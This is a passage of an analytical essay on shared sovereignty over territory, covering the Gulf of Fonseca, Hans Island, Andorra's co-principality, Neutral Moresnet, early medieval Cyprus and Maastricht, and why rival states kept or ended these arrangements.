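Nobody lives on the waters of the Gulf of Fonseca either, but El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua have disputed them for more than a century. Honduras has the most at stake because its entire Pacific coast lies inside the gulf, while El Salvador and Nicaragua hold the two headlands at the entrance. If those two divided the entrance, Honduras would have no waters of its own reaching the ocean. Fishing villages on all three shores also depend on the gulf.

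The idea that the gulf belongs to all three states goes back to a 1917 ruling by the Central American Court of Justice. Nicaragua had signed a treaty in 1914 that allowed the United States to build a naval base on the gulf, and El Salvador sued. The court ruled that the states owned the waters in common, apart from a strip along each coast. Nicaragua refused to accept the ruling. El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war in 1969, made peace in 1980 and in 1986 took their remaining border disputes to the International Court of Justice.

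The chamber that decided the case in 1992 based joint sovereignty on inheritance. Spain had held the gulf as a single bay, the Central American federal republic took over all of it after independence in 1821, and the states that succeeded the republic never divided it. The chamber also found that the three coastal states, as joint owners of the water up to the entrance, had rights in the ocean beyond, which they would have to divide by agreement. Honduras had argued against joint sovereignty, but the ruling gave it the ocean access it wanted.

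The chamber did not extend the sharing to land. It awarded the island of El Tigre to Honduras, and Meanguera and its small neighbour Meanguerita to El Salvador. El Tigre and Meanguera are inhabited, and if the chamber had made them common property, it would have had to decide how three governments would govern them together.

The disputes continued after the judgment. Honduras and El Salvador both claim Conejo, an islet near the Honduran coast whose ownership the chamber did not decide. Naval patrols have repeatedly arrested fishermen from the other countries on the gulf. In October 2021 Honduras and Nicaragua signed a treaty on the boundary between them, including in the gulf. The treaty drew a line through waters that the chamber had given to all three states, and El Salvador, which was not a party, objected. Because no one lives in the shared waters, the three states have not had to argue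 over schools or citizenship there, but fish and access to the ocean have kept them in dispute.

### Worthless places that nobody shares

Low stakes are not enough to make states share territory. Thousands of small islands lie on or near borders, but few are condominiums, and Nakatani lists several that the neighbours dealt with in other ways. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a 0.74-square-kilometre island in the Ussuri river, called Damansky by the Russians and Zhenbao by the Chinese. It became Chinese under a 1991 border agreement. Botswana and Namibia went to the International Court of Justice over Kasikili, or Sedudu, which Samuels describes as an uninhabited sandbar, and the court gave it to Botswana in 1999. Neither Croatia nor Serbia claims Gornja Siga, a piece of land between them in the Danube, where a Czech politician proclaimed his own republic.

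China and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies in 1969, and Zhenbao Island was a convenient place to show their hostility. When relations are bad enough, states can fight over a place that has almost no value of its own. Gornja Siga is the opposite extreme, since neither Croatia nor Serbia wants even a share of it.

Hans Island is the most telling case, because Canada and Denmark are allies and neither had any practical use for it. It is a bare rock of just over one square kilometre in the strait between Greenland and Canada's Ellesmere Island. In 1973 the two countries agreed on a seabed boundary that stopped at one side of the island and resumed at the other, leaving its ownership open. From 1984 they took turns landing on it, planting a flag and leaving a bottle of Canadian whisky or Danish spirits for the other country.

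In June 2022 Canada, Denmark and Greenland agreed to divide Hans Island along a natural cleft, although it looked like an ideal place for a condominium. No one lived there, neither side had much to gain by cheating, and Canada and Denmark were already taking turns claiming it as a joke. In 2015 scholars from the two countries had publicly proposed that they share it. The 2022 agreement provides for Inuit from both sides to keep moving freely across the island, and it also settled a long maritime boundary. The governments signed it a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine and presented it as an example of how states should resolve disputes.

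Canada and Denmark's choice to divide Hans Island fits Hersch Lauterpacht's argument that states friendly enough to run a condominium will find something simpler. Dividing the island was as easy as sharing it, because no one lives there to be cut off from their school or fields. France and Spain could also have drawn a border across Pheasant Island in 1856, and France did propose giving each country half. But Hans Island, unlike Pheasant Island, had no shared past that either government wanted to commemorate, and Canada and Denmark had a boundary to finish.

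## Andorra: a poor valley between two powers that became rich

Two outside lords have shared Andorra since 1278. Unlike Pheasant Island, Andorra had inhabitants throughout, and they did much to keep the arrangement going.

### The settlement of 1278

In 1133 the count of Urgell, in what is now Catalonia, sold his rights over the Andorran valleys to the local bishop. The bishop gave a noble family power there in return for military protection, and that power passed through two marriages to the counts of Foix, on the French side of the Pyrenees. Bascompte (2023), in *Moments perillosos pel manteniment de la jurisdicció d'Andorra*, traces these transfers and the later threats to the shared lordship. The bishops and the counts' family fought each other for nearly a century, until six mediators brought them to a settlement in Lleida on 8 September 1278.

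In a lecture that Alto's *Historian* (2025) summarises, the historian Albert Villaró stresses that the settlement was an arbitral award, not a treaty. It bound both lords and their successors. Only three of the award's twelve clauses dealt specifically with Andorra. Gascón (2019), in *Cosenyoriu asimètric*, explains what they provided:

- Tribute: the lords collected it in alternate years. The bishop could take at most 4,000 sous, while the count had no limit.
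- Justice: each lord appointed a bailiff, and the two bailiffs judged civil and criminal cases together. If one was absent, the other could act alone.
- Soldiers: either lord could call up Andorran men, but not to fight the other lord.

The count, who could collect more, also had to swear homage to the bishop, which made him the bishop's vassal on paper.

Within ten years the count had built a fortified church from which he could watch what the bishop was doing. The two lords met again in 1288 and agreed that neither would build fortresses in Andorra. They also agreed to appoint the valleys' notaries jointly, and every notary had to state in his documents that his authority came from both lords.

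The rules on soldiers and fortresses barred each lord from using Andorra as a base against the other. This reduced the risk, which Fearon and Powell describe, that the territory itself would shift the balance of power. Splitting the revenue would not have reduced that risk.

The Andorrans gradually took over much of the daily government. In 1419 they got permission to elect two or three men from each parish to a council, which could appoint a representative to deal with foreign authorities. The bishop agreed in February, but the count's deputy did not agree until December, and Gascón links the delay to the count's involvement in the Hundred Years' War. The council was the forerunner of today's parliament, the Consell General.

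Even before 1419, the parishes knew how to make use of having two lords. The summary of a parchment in the Consell General's *1390 febrer 28* describes parish officials demanding that the bishop's officer return tribute he had wrongly collected, as the count's judge had ordered. The officer refused to obey the other lord's judge. According to the Consell General's *1364 maig 2 i 3*, the parishes appealed to the bishop and the count when both lords' judges failed to turn up to hold court.

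### From the counts of Foix to the French president

The counts of Foix became kings of Navarre in 1479, and in 1589 one of them became King Henry IV of France. Archontology's *Andorra*, a reference page on the country's rulers, dates the French crown's possession of the count's share to an edict of Louis XIII registered in October 1620.

Andorra's council resisted attempts to treat the valleys as an ordinary French district. When the governor of Foix ordered the Andorrans to pay the French salt tax, they refused to recognise him as their governor, and the dispute reached the king's council in 1611. The king's council upheld the governor as the king's lieutenant in Andorra, but without affecting the settlements of 1278 and 1288.

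France abandoned its share during the Revolution. In 1793 the Andorrans tried to deliver their usual tribute to the administrator of the département that includes Foix, who refused it because France had abolished feudal rights. Napoleon restored the old arrangement by decree on 27 March 1806. In 1812 he made Andorra part of a département in occupied Catalonia, but after his fall a royal ordinance of 1820 confirmed the 1806 decree. The share later passed to the president of the republic.

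The bishop had a good opportunity to take sole control in the 13 years after 1793. His predecessors had called themselves sovereign princes of Andorra since 1663, and a decree of 1762 had declared that its sovereignty belonged to the bishops of Urgell. Yet in 1806 the bishop accepted Napoleon as his fellow ruler, while insisting on his own title. Josep Casañas, bishop from 1879 to 1901, openly denied that France had any rights in Andorra. In 1894 the Consell General petitioned him and the Holy See to recognise two lords, and asked the bishop to call himself "co-prince" instead of "prince". This is the earliest known use of "co-prince".

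So the weaker partner kept claiming the whole of Andorra, and the inhabitants opposed its claims. They probably had good reason, because with two lords they could appeal to one against the other, and each lord found it harder to absorb them.

### Why neither neighbour took it

The bishop's share never passed to Spain, but a papal bull of 1523 gave the Spanish king the right to propose candidates for bishop. Bascompte argues that this indirect control made Spain less interested in annexing Andorra. Spain therefore had less at stake than its power and position would suggest, because it already had some of the influence annexation would have brought.

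Five times between 1396 and 1812 an outside ruler took over Andorra, or tried to:

| Date | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1396 | The king of Aragon confiscated Andorra after the count of Foix invaded Catalonia to claim the Aragonese crown for his wife | He returned the count's share to the count's sister in 1400 |
| 1512–1513 | Ferdinand of Aragon conquered Navarre, confiscated its rulers' lands in his own territories and granted Andorra to his wife, Germaine of Foix | The queen of Navarre went on collecting the tribute |
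| 1642 | France, which then ruled Catalonia, seized the bishop's revenues and reappointed his officials in the French king's name | Spain recovered Catalonia in 1652, and the bishop's rights were restored |
| 1715–1716 | Spanish officials tried to include Andorra when Philip V abolished Catalonia's institutions | The bishop showed that Andorra was not part of Catalonia |
| 1812 | Napoleon attached Andorra to occupied Catalonia | France lost Catalonia |

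Each of these rulers was fighting for something much larger than Andorra, such as Catalonia, Navarre or the crown of Aragon, and Andorra came with it. This supports the view that the valleys had little value of their own. Bascompte makes the same judgement about 1659, when France and Spain redrew their frontier in the Treaty of the Pyrenees. He finds no record that the negotiators discussed Andorra, and thinks they had no reason to, since it had no strategic or economic value and both crowns already had a presence there.

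Yet poverty did not protect Pallars Sobirà, the next county to the west. Bascompte describes it as an isolated mountain district that few rulers coveted, probably because it was poor, and compares its situation to Andorra's. Ferdinand still ordered its conquest in 1484, and it was complete by 1488. Andorra's low value may explain why no one tried hard to take it, but a king could have taken it without much effort.

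Shared lordship was not enough to keep a territory separate either. The nearby town of Organyà also had two lords under a similar settlement, and Gascón notes that it lost its separate status after the crown took over the count's share. Andorra came close to the same outcome in 1513. If Germaine of Foix had taken possession, both lords would have been subjects of the same king.

Historians disagree about why that transfer failed. Gascón relies on a church history written in the 1760s, according to which Germaine declined Andorra because she would have had to swear homage to the bishop, who was her husband's vassal. If this is true, a ceremonial clause from 1278 saved the arrangement. But the church history was written 250 years after the events and comes from the bishop's own diocese, so it may be biased in his favor. Bascompte reports that Germaine sent an agent to take possession and confirmed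 the Andorrans' privileges in 1514. His unconfirmed hypothesis is that the bishop helped Andorra regain its independence.

Villaró argues that the co-lordship survived because its two lords were roughly equal, a bishop backed by the pope and an increasingly powerful count. This explanation fits 1278 well but not the centuries after 1589, when one lord was the king of France and the other was a bishop with a small mountain diocese. By then, the balance that mattered was between France and Spain. Gascón puts more weight on the differences between the lords. As the counts became kings, they had bigger concerns elsewhere, and their share of Andorra ended up with a ruler whom no king of Spain could easily dispossess.

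Organyà supports this last point, since its two shares did not stay in the hands of rival powers. The buffer explanation is therefore partly right. France seems to have wanted to keep Spain from controlling Andorra alone. In 1601 Henry IV expelled the Inquisition, which the bishop had brought in from Barcelona. Bascompte says the king saw the Inquisition as a threat to the balance between the lords. According to Wikipedia's *History of Andorra*, France stationed troops there during the Spanish Civil War and kept them there until 1940 to prevent Spanish encroachment.

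France's behaviour when it held Catalonia also fits. In 1642 and 1812 it had no rival on the other side of Andorra, and both times it took control of the whole territory. But in 1643 Louis XIII announced that he did not want Andorra joined to Catalonia or the neighbouring counties, so he was not simply waiting for a chance to annex it.

But Andorra was nearly worthless as a military barrier, because French and Spanish armies could meet almost anywhere else in the Pyrenees, and did so repeatedly. Lying between two rivals did not usually protect small territories either. Under the 1659 treaty France took part of Cerdanya, Andorra's neighbour to the east, and Spain kept the rest. The Aran valley changed hands several times before it ended up in Spain. By sharing Andorra, France mostly gained the assurance that Spain did not have it. This was worth very little in itself, but it was enough to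 make a quarrel over Andorra not worthwhile for either side.

### Wealth without annexation

FEE, an American free-market foundation, quotes the writer Thomas Eccardt, who puts the bishop's tribute at about eight dollars, six hams and six cheeses. These amounts presumably describe the tribute in its later, symbolic form. Andorra remained poor until after the Second World War, when tourism, trade and banking made it prosperous. If the sharing had lasted only because Andorra was worth little, France or Spain should then have put pressure on the arrangement, but neither tried to annex the country.

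One reason is that a place can have rich inhabitants and still be worth little to a large state. Andorra has about 85,000 people. France has roughly 800 inhabitants for each of them and Spain nearly 600, so even a very rich Andorra would add little to either country's revenue. Seizing it would also have done the annexing state more harm than before, because France and Spain were at peace and annexation would have damaged that state's relations with the other neighbour and the rest of Europe. In the condition for equal sharing, V had grown but was still small next to c.

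Much of the new wealth also depended on Andorra staying separate. French and Spanish visitors shopped there because taxes were lower than at home, and depositors used its banks for similar reasons. A state that annexed Andorra and applied its own taxes would have destroyed much of that wealth, whereas oil or farmland would have kept its value after a change of ruler.

Andorra's wealth did not go to the co-princes. Their tribute did not grow with the economy, and neither prince could tax the shops, so they had no growing revenue to argue over.

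By the end of the twentieth century they had also given up most of their power. Soler Parício, who studies Andorran politics in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, notes that the country was late to adopt a constitution and the rule of law. According to the chronology in International Constitutional Law, an online collection, the change began with wider voting rights in 1970 and 1977. Parliament appointed the first prime minister in 1981, and a separate executive followed in 1982.

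The Constitution of Andorra (1993) provides that the Andorran people exercise sovereignty. It also gave the co-princes' equality a constitutional basis for the first time. The encyclopedia entry *Principality of Andorra* describes their role as largely ceremonial, with no power to veto the government's acts.

A simple explanation for why the co-principality still exists is that the co-princes no longer have much to compete for. This fits the years since 1993 well, but it cannot explain why no one annexed Andorra in the decades before, when the country was already getting rich and the co-princes still had real authority, let alone in the previous six centuries. The co-princes kept their positions by losing most of their shared authority to the Andorrans, who had been gaining control of local affairs since 1419.

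Perkins (2014), in *Edification from the Andorran Model*, surveys the history of condominiums, asks why Andorra has remained one for "over eight centuries" and is optimistic about their use in present-day land disputes. The figure is too high, since the condominium dates from 1278, 736 years before he wrote. His optimism is hard to justify. Villaró points out that shared lordships between a bishop and a secular lord were common in the Middle Ages and that nearly all of them disappeared, so Andorra is an exception. Andorra also has a bishop as one of its two rulers, an arrangement that governments wanting to share Kashmir today could not copy.

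The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Balancing Tradition and Constitutionalism in Europe's Micro Jurisdictions* (2026) attributes the stability of Europe's smallest states to continuity, but this explanation is nearly circular because continuity is itself a form of stability.

### The bishop's threat to abdicate

The co-princes have little power left, but one of them has held up an important law for years. Andorra bans abortion even in cases of rape or danger to the mother's life, and its government has been negotiating a reform with the Holy See since 2023. The Pillar's *Andorran PM says abortion to be legal by April* (2026) reports that a law needs only one co-prince's signature and that the French president usually signs contentious ones. The bishop therefore cannot block a reform by refusing to sign.

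The bishop can, however, abdicate. Joan-Enric Vives, the previous bishop, threatened to do so if Andorra legalised abortion, according to The Pillar's *Andorran minister says abortion will be decriminalized before next election*. Around 2024 the Holy See seemed ready to accept a limited reform if the bishop did not have to approve it. When this became public, Catholics in Andorra and Spain protested, the government backed down and the Church took a firmer position.

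Prime minister Xavier Espot said in September 2026 that he would pass a law decriminalising abortion before the elections of April 2027 "whether the Holy See likes it or not". But Europa Press' *Andorra quiere aprobar la despenalización del aborto antes de finalizar la legislatura* also reports that he ruled out any reform that allowed abortions inside the country, because it could lead the bishop to abdicate.

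The bill the government presented on 28 October stayed within that limit. Boursorama's *Andorre en voie de dépénaliser partiellement l'avortement* reports that it would end criminal penalties for women, who currently face six months in prison. Doctors would still risk three years in prison and a five-year ban from practising, so women would still have to travel to France or Spain for an abortion. The Pillar had reported in June that the bill would also remove professional sanctions on doctors. The feminist activist Vanessa Mendoza Cortés called the bill a first step but said it gave women no right to an abortion.

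The bishop's influence comes from how much trouble his departure would cause. Here the partner threatens to give up its share, whereas in the bargaining models a partner threatens to take more than its share. The threat works because the Andorran government wants to keep the co-principality more than it wants to legalise abortion. It would not work against a government that was willing to let Andorra become a republic.

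In November Gazeta do Povo's *Bispo católico enfrenta pressão para assinar lei que descriminaliza aborto* (2026) reported that the government was pressing the current bishop, Josep-Lluís Serrano Pentinat, to sign the bill decriminalising abortion. Spirit FM's *Why Andorra has a bishop for a prince* said he would not sign it. Since the French president's signature is enough to make the bill law, the government presumably wanted an indication that the bishop would stay.

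## Neutral Moresnet: a zinc mine that ran out

Neutral Moresnet, a triangle of 3.5 square kilometres near Aachen, held the richest zinc mine in Europe when Prussia and the Netherlands began to share it in 1816. Unlike Andorra, which grew richer under its two princes, it had lost its only source of value by the late 1880s, because the mine had run out. If low value protects a condominium, the partners should have got on better afterwards.

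### One mine and two border commissions

Historians disagree about what went wrong at the Congress of Vienna, which redrew Europe's borders after Napoleon's defeat. Samuels writes that its Final Act of 1815 omitted the district. Robelin (2017), in *Cartographier la frontière de l'indivis*, argues that two of its articles gave the same land to both states. The border treaty that Prussia and the Netherlands signed in Aachen on 26 June 1816 suggests that the Vienna texts were too vague (Dutch parliamentary papers: *Tractaten gesloten met Pruissen en Salm-Salm over de grensscheidingen*, 1816). According to Article 17, they had promised Prussia a small part of the canton of Aubel, and the two states' border commissions could not agree on how to divide the canton.

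The commissions discussed Moresnet on 21 May 1816, at their fiftieth session. Robelin recounts that the Dutch gave way on several nearby villages but refused to leave the zinc mine under Prussian control. The commissioners therefore drew two straight lines through the commune of Moresnet, giving the land to the west to the Netherlands and the land to the east to Prussia. The wedge in between, which contained the mine, came under common administration until the two governments could settle the question, and neither army could occupy it. Prussia, which had been occupying the district alone, gave up sole control in February 1817.

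In the same treaty, the commissioners solved a similar problem over coal without sharing any territory. Prussia received parts of Kerkrade and Rolduc, where the Dutch government had mines. The Dutch kept the right to mine there, and Prussia could neither tax the coal nor send its engineers to direct the work.

The commissioners also partly separated control of the zinc from control of the land. Under Article 31, the Liège inventor Jean-Jacques Dony and his partners kept their concession to mine calamine, the zinc ore, whichever government ruled the district. They also had to keep supplying the copper works of both states at the prices set in the concession. Because each state's industry could buy the ore either way, the stakes in ruling the district were much lower than the value of the mine. A partner that seized the district could have taxed and policed it. It could also have cancelled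 the concession, but the seizure and the cancellation would each have broken the treaty.

*To Govern, or Not to Govern* (Press, 2012) argues that both governments expected to do better economically by leaving the district unattached to either state. The nearby RWTH Aachen University says the two shared the mine's revenue. The treaty contains no such provision, so any split must have rested on another agreement. In 1816 each government clearly wanted to keep the mine out of the other's hands, and joint administration achieved that for both.

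### French law by default

Samuels credits the treaty with a full set of rules for governing the district. But the article he cites for joint law-making is about border rivers, and Article 17 contains only the common administration and the ban on troops. The partners worked out most of the rest as problems arose:

- Law: the codes of Napoleon's empire stayed in force, and neither government could amend or replace them without the other.
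- Government: each state appointed a commissioner. The two commissioners chose a mayor, who from 1841 had a small appointed council.
- Police: officers of the two states had to act together. From 1853 the commissioners could call in forces from their own countries when they needed them.
- Courts: the parties to a civil case could choose between the court in Verviers, on the Belgian side, and the one in Aachen.
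- Citizenship: workers who moved in kept their nationality and answered to their own country's criminal law. The original inhabitants, known as neutrals, could each choose which country's laws applied to them.
- Military service: from 1817 no inhabitant had to serve in either army.

The exemption from military service soon attracted men who wanted to avoid serving. Belgium ended the exemption for its own citizens in 1854 and Germany did the same in 1874, so only the neutrals remained exempt. In 1820 the partners had defined neutrals as people who lived in the district when the treaty was signed or who settled there within the next four years. Neither government needed the other's consent to end the exemption, because each was legislating for its own citizens and not for the territory.

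Changing the territory's law was much harder. Partners in a condominium often fail to agree, so the law that applies by default matters a great deal. In Moresnet, the default was a complete body of law that belonged to neither partner, so neither could gain an advantage simply by refusing to negotiate. The judges probably had little trouble applying it, because both Verviers and Aachen had been under French rule until 1814. Samuels thinks keeping the existing code helped to sustain the condominium, and he is probably right. If the default had been Prussian law, Prussia would have had a reason to block every reform and the Dutch a reason to walk out.

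The disadvantage was that the law became outdated. Robelin counts only five orders that the two governments issued for the district in almost a century. They approved a communal tax in 1862, 46 years after the treaty, and then a dog tax, a police regulation, a tax on drinks and a public health law. The mining company did much of what a government would normally do. It ran the schools, built a church, set up a relief fund for its workers and lent the mayor his office. Its factory director was one of the mayor's two deputies.

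In the early 1900s French and German investors opened a casino in Moresnet, because the old French law did not mention roulette. Both governments wanted it closed. Instead of amending the law, their lawyers argued, in what Robelin considers slightly bad faith, that Napoleon's rules against large public gatherings applied to it. The casino closed, a second one opened as a private club, and the police shut that down too. Samuels's suggestion that an old code makes a condominium more transparent is only partly right, because everyone could read the law but the governments were prepared to stretch it when they disliked the result.

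### A rich mine and a stronger Prussia

The Netherlands proposed a settlement in 1819, and Prussia rejected it. Belgium took over the Dutch share when it became independent in 1830, and another attempt to settle the question failed. The 1839 peace treaty between Belgium and the Netherlands left the district as it was.

The mine was the centre of the Vieille-Montagne company, which French and Belgian investors founded in 1837 with a capital of 5 million and 932 workers. The company became one of the most powerful in Europe, with sites in Germany, Sweden, Spain and Latin America. The district's population grew from about 250 in 1816 to 3,038 in 1901, of whom 1,380 were German, 918 Belgian, 308 Dutch and only 432 neutral. Residents paid no import tariffs to either neighbour and very little tax, about one franc a year according to newspapers of the time.

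Belgium repeatedly asked for talks about a joint commission to end the arrangement. At one point the Prussian authorities left these requests unanswered for two years, which Robelin suggests was long enough to tire the Belgians of asking. He concludes from the archives that the question mostly bored both governments. In Ostbelgien's *Crossing into no-man's-land*, Céline Ruess, director of the local museum, calls Moresnet a provisional arrangement that lasted a century. This fits poorly with Samuels's view that many condominiums failed because the partners treated them as temporary from the start. Moresnet's partners wrote into their treaty that the sharing was temporary, yet it lasted longer than most condominiums that were meant to be permanent.

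Prussia's restraint is harder to explain than its delay. Between 1864 and 1871 it defeated Denmark, Austria and France and became the core of the German Empire. Its partner in Moresnet was by then a small country, the mine was still producing, and the treaty allowed no garrison there. According to the bargaining theory, such a large shift in power should have made it hard to keep splitting a valuable territory equally.

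Moresnet probably lasted because Prussia had little to gain from seizing it and much to lose. German industry could already buy the zinc, and the company that mined it had French and Belgian owners. An attack on the district would have been an attack on Belgium, whose neutrality the great powers, including Prussia, had guaranteed in 1839. A quarrel with Britain and France over 3.5 square kilometres would have done Prussia far more harm than a mining village's taxes could offset.

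### After the zinc

In 1888 the European press reported that the mine was exhausted and expected the condominium to end. French newspapers announced that Germany was about to annex the district. In 1890 the press reported that Germany would take the village and Belgium the forest. Similar stories of imminent partition appeared in at least eight of the years between 1899 and 1908, and in 1910 there was a rumour that Belgium would exchange land in the Congo for Germany's share. Robelin found little sign in the archives that the governments were negotiating.

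Samuels writes that Prussia took a more aggressive stance from around 1900 and was accused of obstructing the administration to force a settlement. His source is a 1904 article in a French law journal. French writers at the time tended to suspect Germany, and French newspapers compared Moresnet to Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken from France in 1871. The accusation may still be true, but it is weak evidence that Prussia behaved much worse than before.

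If this is true, Prussia reversed its conduct. It had put off a settlement while the mine was rich, and it tried to force one once the ore had gone. The claim that falling value protects a condominium predicts the opposite. Low value removes the temptation to seize a territory, but it also removes the reason for sharing it. Suppose two partners split a territory's yield equally, and sharing costs each of them 5 a year in smuggling, legal disputes and officials' time. If the territory yields 100 a year, each partner gets 45 after these costs. If it yields 6, each loses 2, and both would be better off if either of them owned the whole territory.

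Moresnet did cause its neighbours this kind of trouble. Smugglers used it to move goods into three countries, and customs officers hesitated to enter because their powers there were unclear. Some of the trouble was trivial. In 1910 a newspaper reported that officers had stopped a young woman for carrying undeclared tarts across the border. Both governments considered the casinos more serious.

Prussia probably also had aims unrelated to zinc. Nearly half of the inhabitants were German in 1901. Robelin argues that by the end of the nineteenth century people found it hard to imagine a territory that did not belong to one nation. Atlases that had once shown Moresnet as a line on the border, or not at all, now showed it as a dot and then as a coloured area, like a country. On the checklist that Hensel and his colleagues used to score disputed land, the district had lost its points for resources,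 but it still adjoined each claimant's homeland and now mattered more for identity. Its overall value to the claimants may therefore have fallen much less than the mine's output.

The Andorrans helped Andorra last, but Moresnet's inhabitants had no elected council, and most were citizens of a neighbouring state who had come for work. The mine's doctor, Wilhelm Molly, tried to give the district a separate identity. He printed postage stamps, which both governments banned within days, and later promoted a plan to turn Moresnet into a state whose language would be Esperanto, an invented international language. The plan drew press coverage from several countries, but few residents learned Esperanto. The two governments could cooperate quickly against casinos and stamps because neither wanted anyone else to profit from their failure to settle the border.

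### Annexation and the Treaty of Versailles

German troops entered Moresnet on 3 August 1914, on the way into Belgium. Samuels dates the German annexation of the district to 1915 and Robelin to 1916. French and then Belgian troops arrived in November 1918, and the Treaty of Versailles gave Moresnet to Belgium in 1919. Belgium formally incorporated it on 10 January 1920, according to The Low Countries, a magazine about Flanders and the Netherlands.

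Germany invaded Belgium to reach France, not to take Moresnet, which lay beside the main road from Aachen to Liège. Annexing the district was a separate decision, which shows that Germany still wanted the other half if it could take it with no extra effort. Once the German army held most of Belgium, p was close to 1 and c close to 0 in the condition for equal sharing, and in that situation any shared territory of value is unsafe.

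Belgium did not want to share the district after its victory either. The peace treaty also gave it the Prussian part of Moresnet and the surrounding cantons, so the district, unlike the Moselle, no longer lay on the border with Germany.

In 1925, in a case about compensation for war damage, Belgium's highest court ruled that Moresnet had belonged to the Netherlands since 1815 and to Belgium since 1830. The court saw joint rule as merely an obstacle that the peace treaty had removed. Samuels notes that neither partner ever gave up its original claim to the territory. This is the main weakness of the condominium as a model. The partners had agreed to postpone the question of ownership, and the French code, the two commissioners and the ban on troops made the delay bearable.

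It is therefore fairer to say that a war over other issues ended the condominium than that the arrangement failed. Without the war, Prussia and Belgium would probably have partitioned or traded the district within a few decades, as the newspapers kept predicting. But neither tried to take the district by force in 98 years, though the mine was rich for most of that time.

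## Valuable lands that rivals shared for centuries: Cyprus, Maastricht and the Swiss common bailiwicks

Cyprus, the fortress city of Maastricht and the districts that Swiss cantons ruled together all had taxpaying inhabitants, and each was shared for more than 250 years. They are therefore the hardest cases to reconcile with the view that states share only land they hardly want. The Byzantine Empire and the caliphate, the Muslim state that ruled first from Syria and later from Iraq, went on sharing Cyprus while their armies fought each other on the mainland. Germany, by contrast, annexed Moresnet a year after going to war with Belgium.

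### Cyprus: two tax collectors and no garrison

Muʿāwiya, the Muslim governor of Syria, attacked Cyprus between 648 and 650. He then made terms with the islanders rather than with the Byzantine emperor, according to the ninth-century historian al-Balādhurī, whose account Lynch (2016) examines in *Cyprus and Its Legal and Historiographical Significance in Early Islamic History*. The Cypriots would pay the Muslims 7,200 dinars a year and could go on paying the Byzantines a similar sum. They would fight for neither side, but they had to report Byzantine movements to the Muslims. Muʿāwiya also built a town on the island and stationed troops there. His son Yazīd, caliph from 680 to 683, withdrew the troops and ordered the town destroyed.

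The two empires agreed in the 680s to divide the taxes of Cyprus equally. Lynch dates this to 685, and other historians put it as late as 688. Caliph ʿAbd al-Malik made the agreement with Emperor Justinian II because he was fighting a civil war and could not risk a second enemy.

The same treaty divided the taxes of Armenia and Iberia, in the southern Caucasus. Armenia had the same sharing rule as Cyprus, but the caliphate had conquered it by the early eighth century. An army could march into Armenia and stay, whereas either empire would have needed a garrison to hold Cyprus and a fleet able to supply it against the other's ships. In the condition for equal sharing, c was therefore much higher for Cyprus than for Armenia, which probably did more to preserve the arrangement on the island than the rule of equal halves.

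Historians disagree about how far Cyprus was a condominium. *The Island of Cyprus in the Early Islamic World*, a conference paper, notes that some doubt the usual view that it was one because certain Byzantine writers described the island as lost to the empire. But archaeologists have found signs of a continuing link to Constantinople, and Byzantine officials and clergy seem to have had the greater influence from the early eighth century. The surviving Arabic histories date from the ninth century or later, long after the treaty.

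The best evidence is a set of letters from about 790. The governor of the Syrian frontier accused the Cypriots of breaking their agreement and asked eight leading jurists whether he could make war on them. Abū ʿUbayd, a legal scholar and later a judge in the region, found the replies in the governor's register and summarised them. Lynch thinks the letters are genuine. One jurist wanted harsh punishment, and three wanted to move the population to Muslim or Byzantine territory, whichever the people preferred. Abū ʿUbayd counted a majority for keeping the agreement, because nobody had shown that the whole community was guilty.

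The jurists had trouble classifying the islanders. Yaḥyā b. Ḥamza wrote that the Cypriots were "the people of ransom" rather than a protected people like the Christians of conquered Egypt. They paid to be left alone, and the Muslims did not owe them defence. On this view the caliphate had a claim on the island's money but not sovereignty over it, so Cyprus fits the definition of a condominium only loosely.

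The sharing also broke down several times. In about 743 Caliph al-Walīd II suspected some Cypriots of disloyalty and deported many of them to Syria, but the next caliph sent them home. Muslim forces raided the island again under Hārūn al-Rashīd (reigned 786–809), taking prisoners whom they later returned. According to the encyclopedia entry *Cyprus in the Middle Ages*, the Byzantines recaptured Cyprus under Emperor Basil I (reigned 867–886) and made it an ordinary province for seven years before the old arrangement resumed. The "300 years" of joint rule were therefore about 277, with interruptions.

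After most of these breaches, both empires returned to the earlier terms. The Muslims punished the islanders for helping the Byzantines, which let them respond to a breach without trying to take the island permanently. This resembled Elinor Ostrom's graduated sanctions, except that the punishment fell on the Cypriots instead of the other empire.

Leaving Cyprus undefended let each empire's fleet call there on the way to raid the other's coast, and it kept the enemy from turning the island into a permanent naval base. Lynch judges that Cyprus was an important staging point but not worth a long and costly war to either side. The tribute was about 30 kilograms of gold a year, a small sum for an empire that also taxed Egypt. The island's fertile land and shipbuilding were worth more, but a war would have damaged them.

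On the mainland, around the Taurus mountains, the two sides resettled people or drove them out and destroyed towns that might help an invader. When the Muslims accused the frontier town of Arabissos of helping the enemy, Caliph ʿUmar offered its people double the value of their property to leave, then destroyed the town. Cyprus, by contrast, kept its towns and trade, and its pottery and coins show that the islanders dealt with both empires.

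The Byzantine emperor Nikephoros II Phokas took sole control of Cyprus in 965. By then the caliphate had broken up into rival states, and that year his armies finished conquering Cilicia, the mainland coast nearest the island. The sharing ended soon after one partner could seize Cyprus without much fear of a counterattack, as the bargaining theory would predict.

### Maastricht: shared courts and a Dutch garrison

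The bishop of Liège and the duke of Brabant shared Maastricht, on the river Meuse, from the early thirteenth century. *Commissarissen-deciseurs te Maastricht* (Berkvens, 2023), a guide to the city's appeal courts, describes the arrangement as a single government with separate justice. Every inhabitant was a subject of one lord or the other. Under a charter of 1283, each lord judged his own subjects and kept the income from these cases. The bishop's court sat on Wednesdays and the duke's on Fridays, in the same place, and each lord had his own site for executions. A joint lower court dealt with minor cases.

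Each lord could therefore collect most of his legal income without the other's help. The hardest question was who would hear appeals. In 1530 Emperor Charles V, who was also duke of Brabant, annexed Maastricht to Brabant to stop its people from appealing to the imperial court. The bishop who shared the city with him, the bishop's subjects there and the estates of the Holy Roman Empire all objected. In 1537 Charles gave up the annexation, and the city gave up its appeals to the empire.

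From 1547 each lord sent two commissioners to Maastricht every July. Each pair heard appeals from its own lord's high court, and all four sat together to hear appeals from the joint court. Another four officials prepared the cases. The lords needed further agreements in 1560, 1615 and 1621 to settle which court could try which cases.

Charles V was by far the stronger partner but failed to keep Maastricht. Berkvens attributes the city's earlier independence to its skill in playing its two lords off against each other, as the Andorran parishes did. By the sixteenth century the bishops were too weak for this to work, and the city relied on its legal ties to the empire instead. It thus had the outside support that Samuels recommends for condominiums, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

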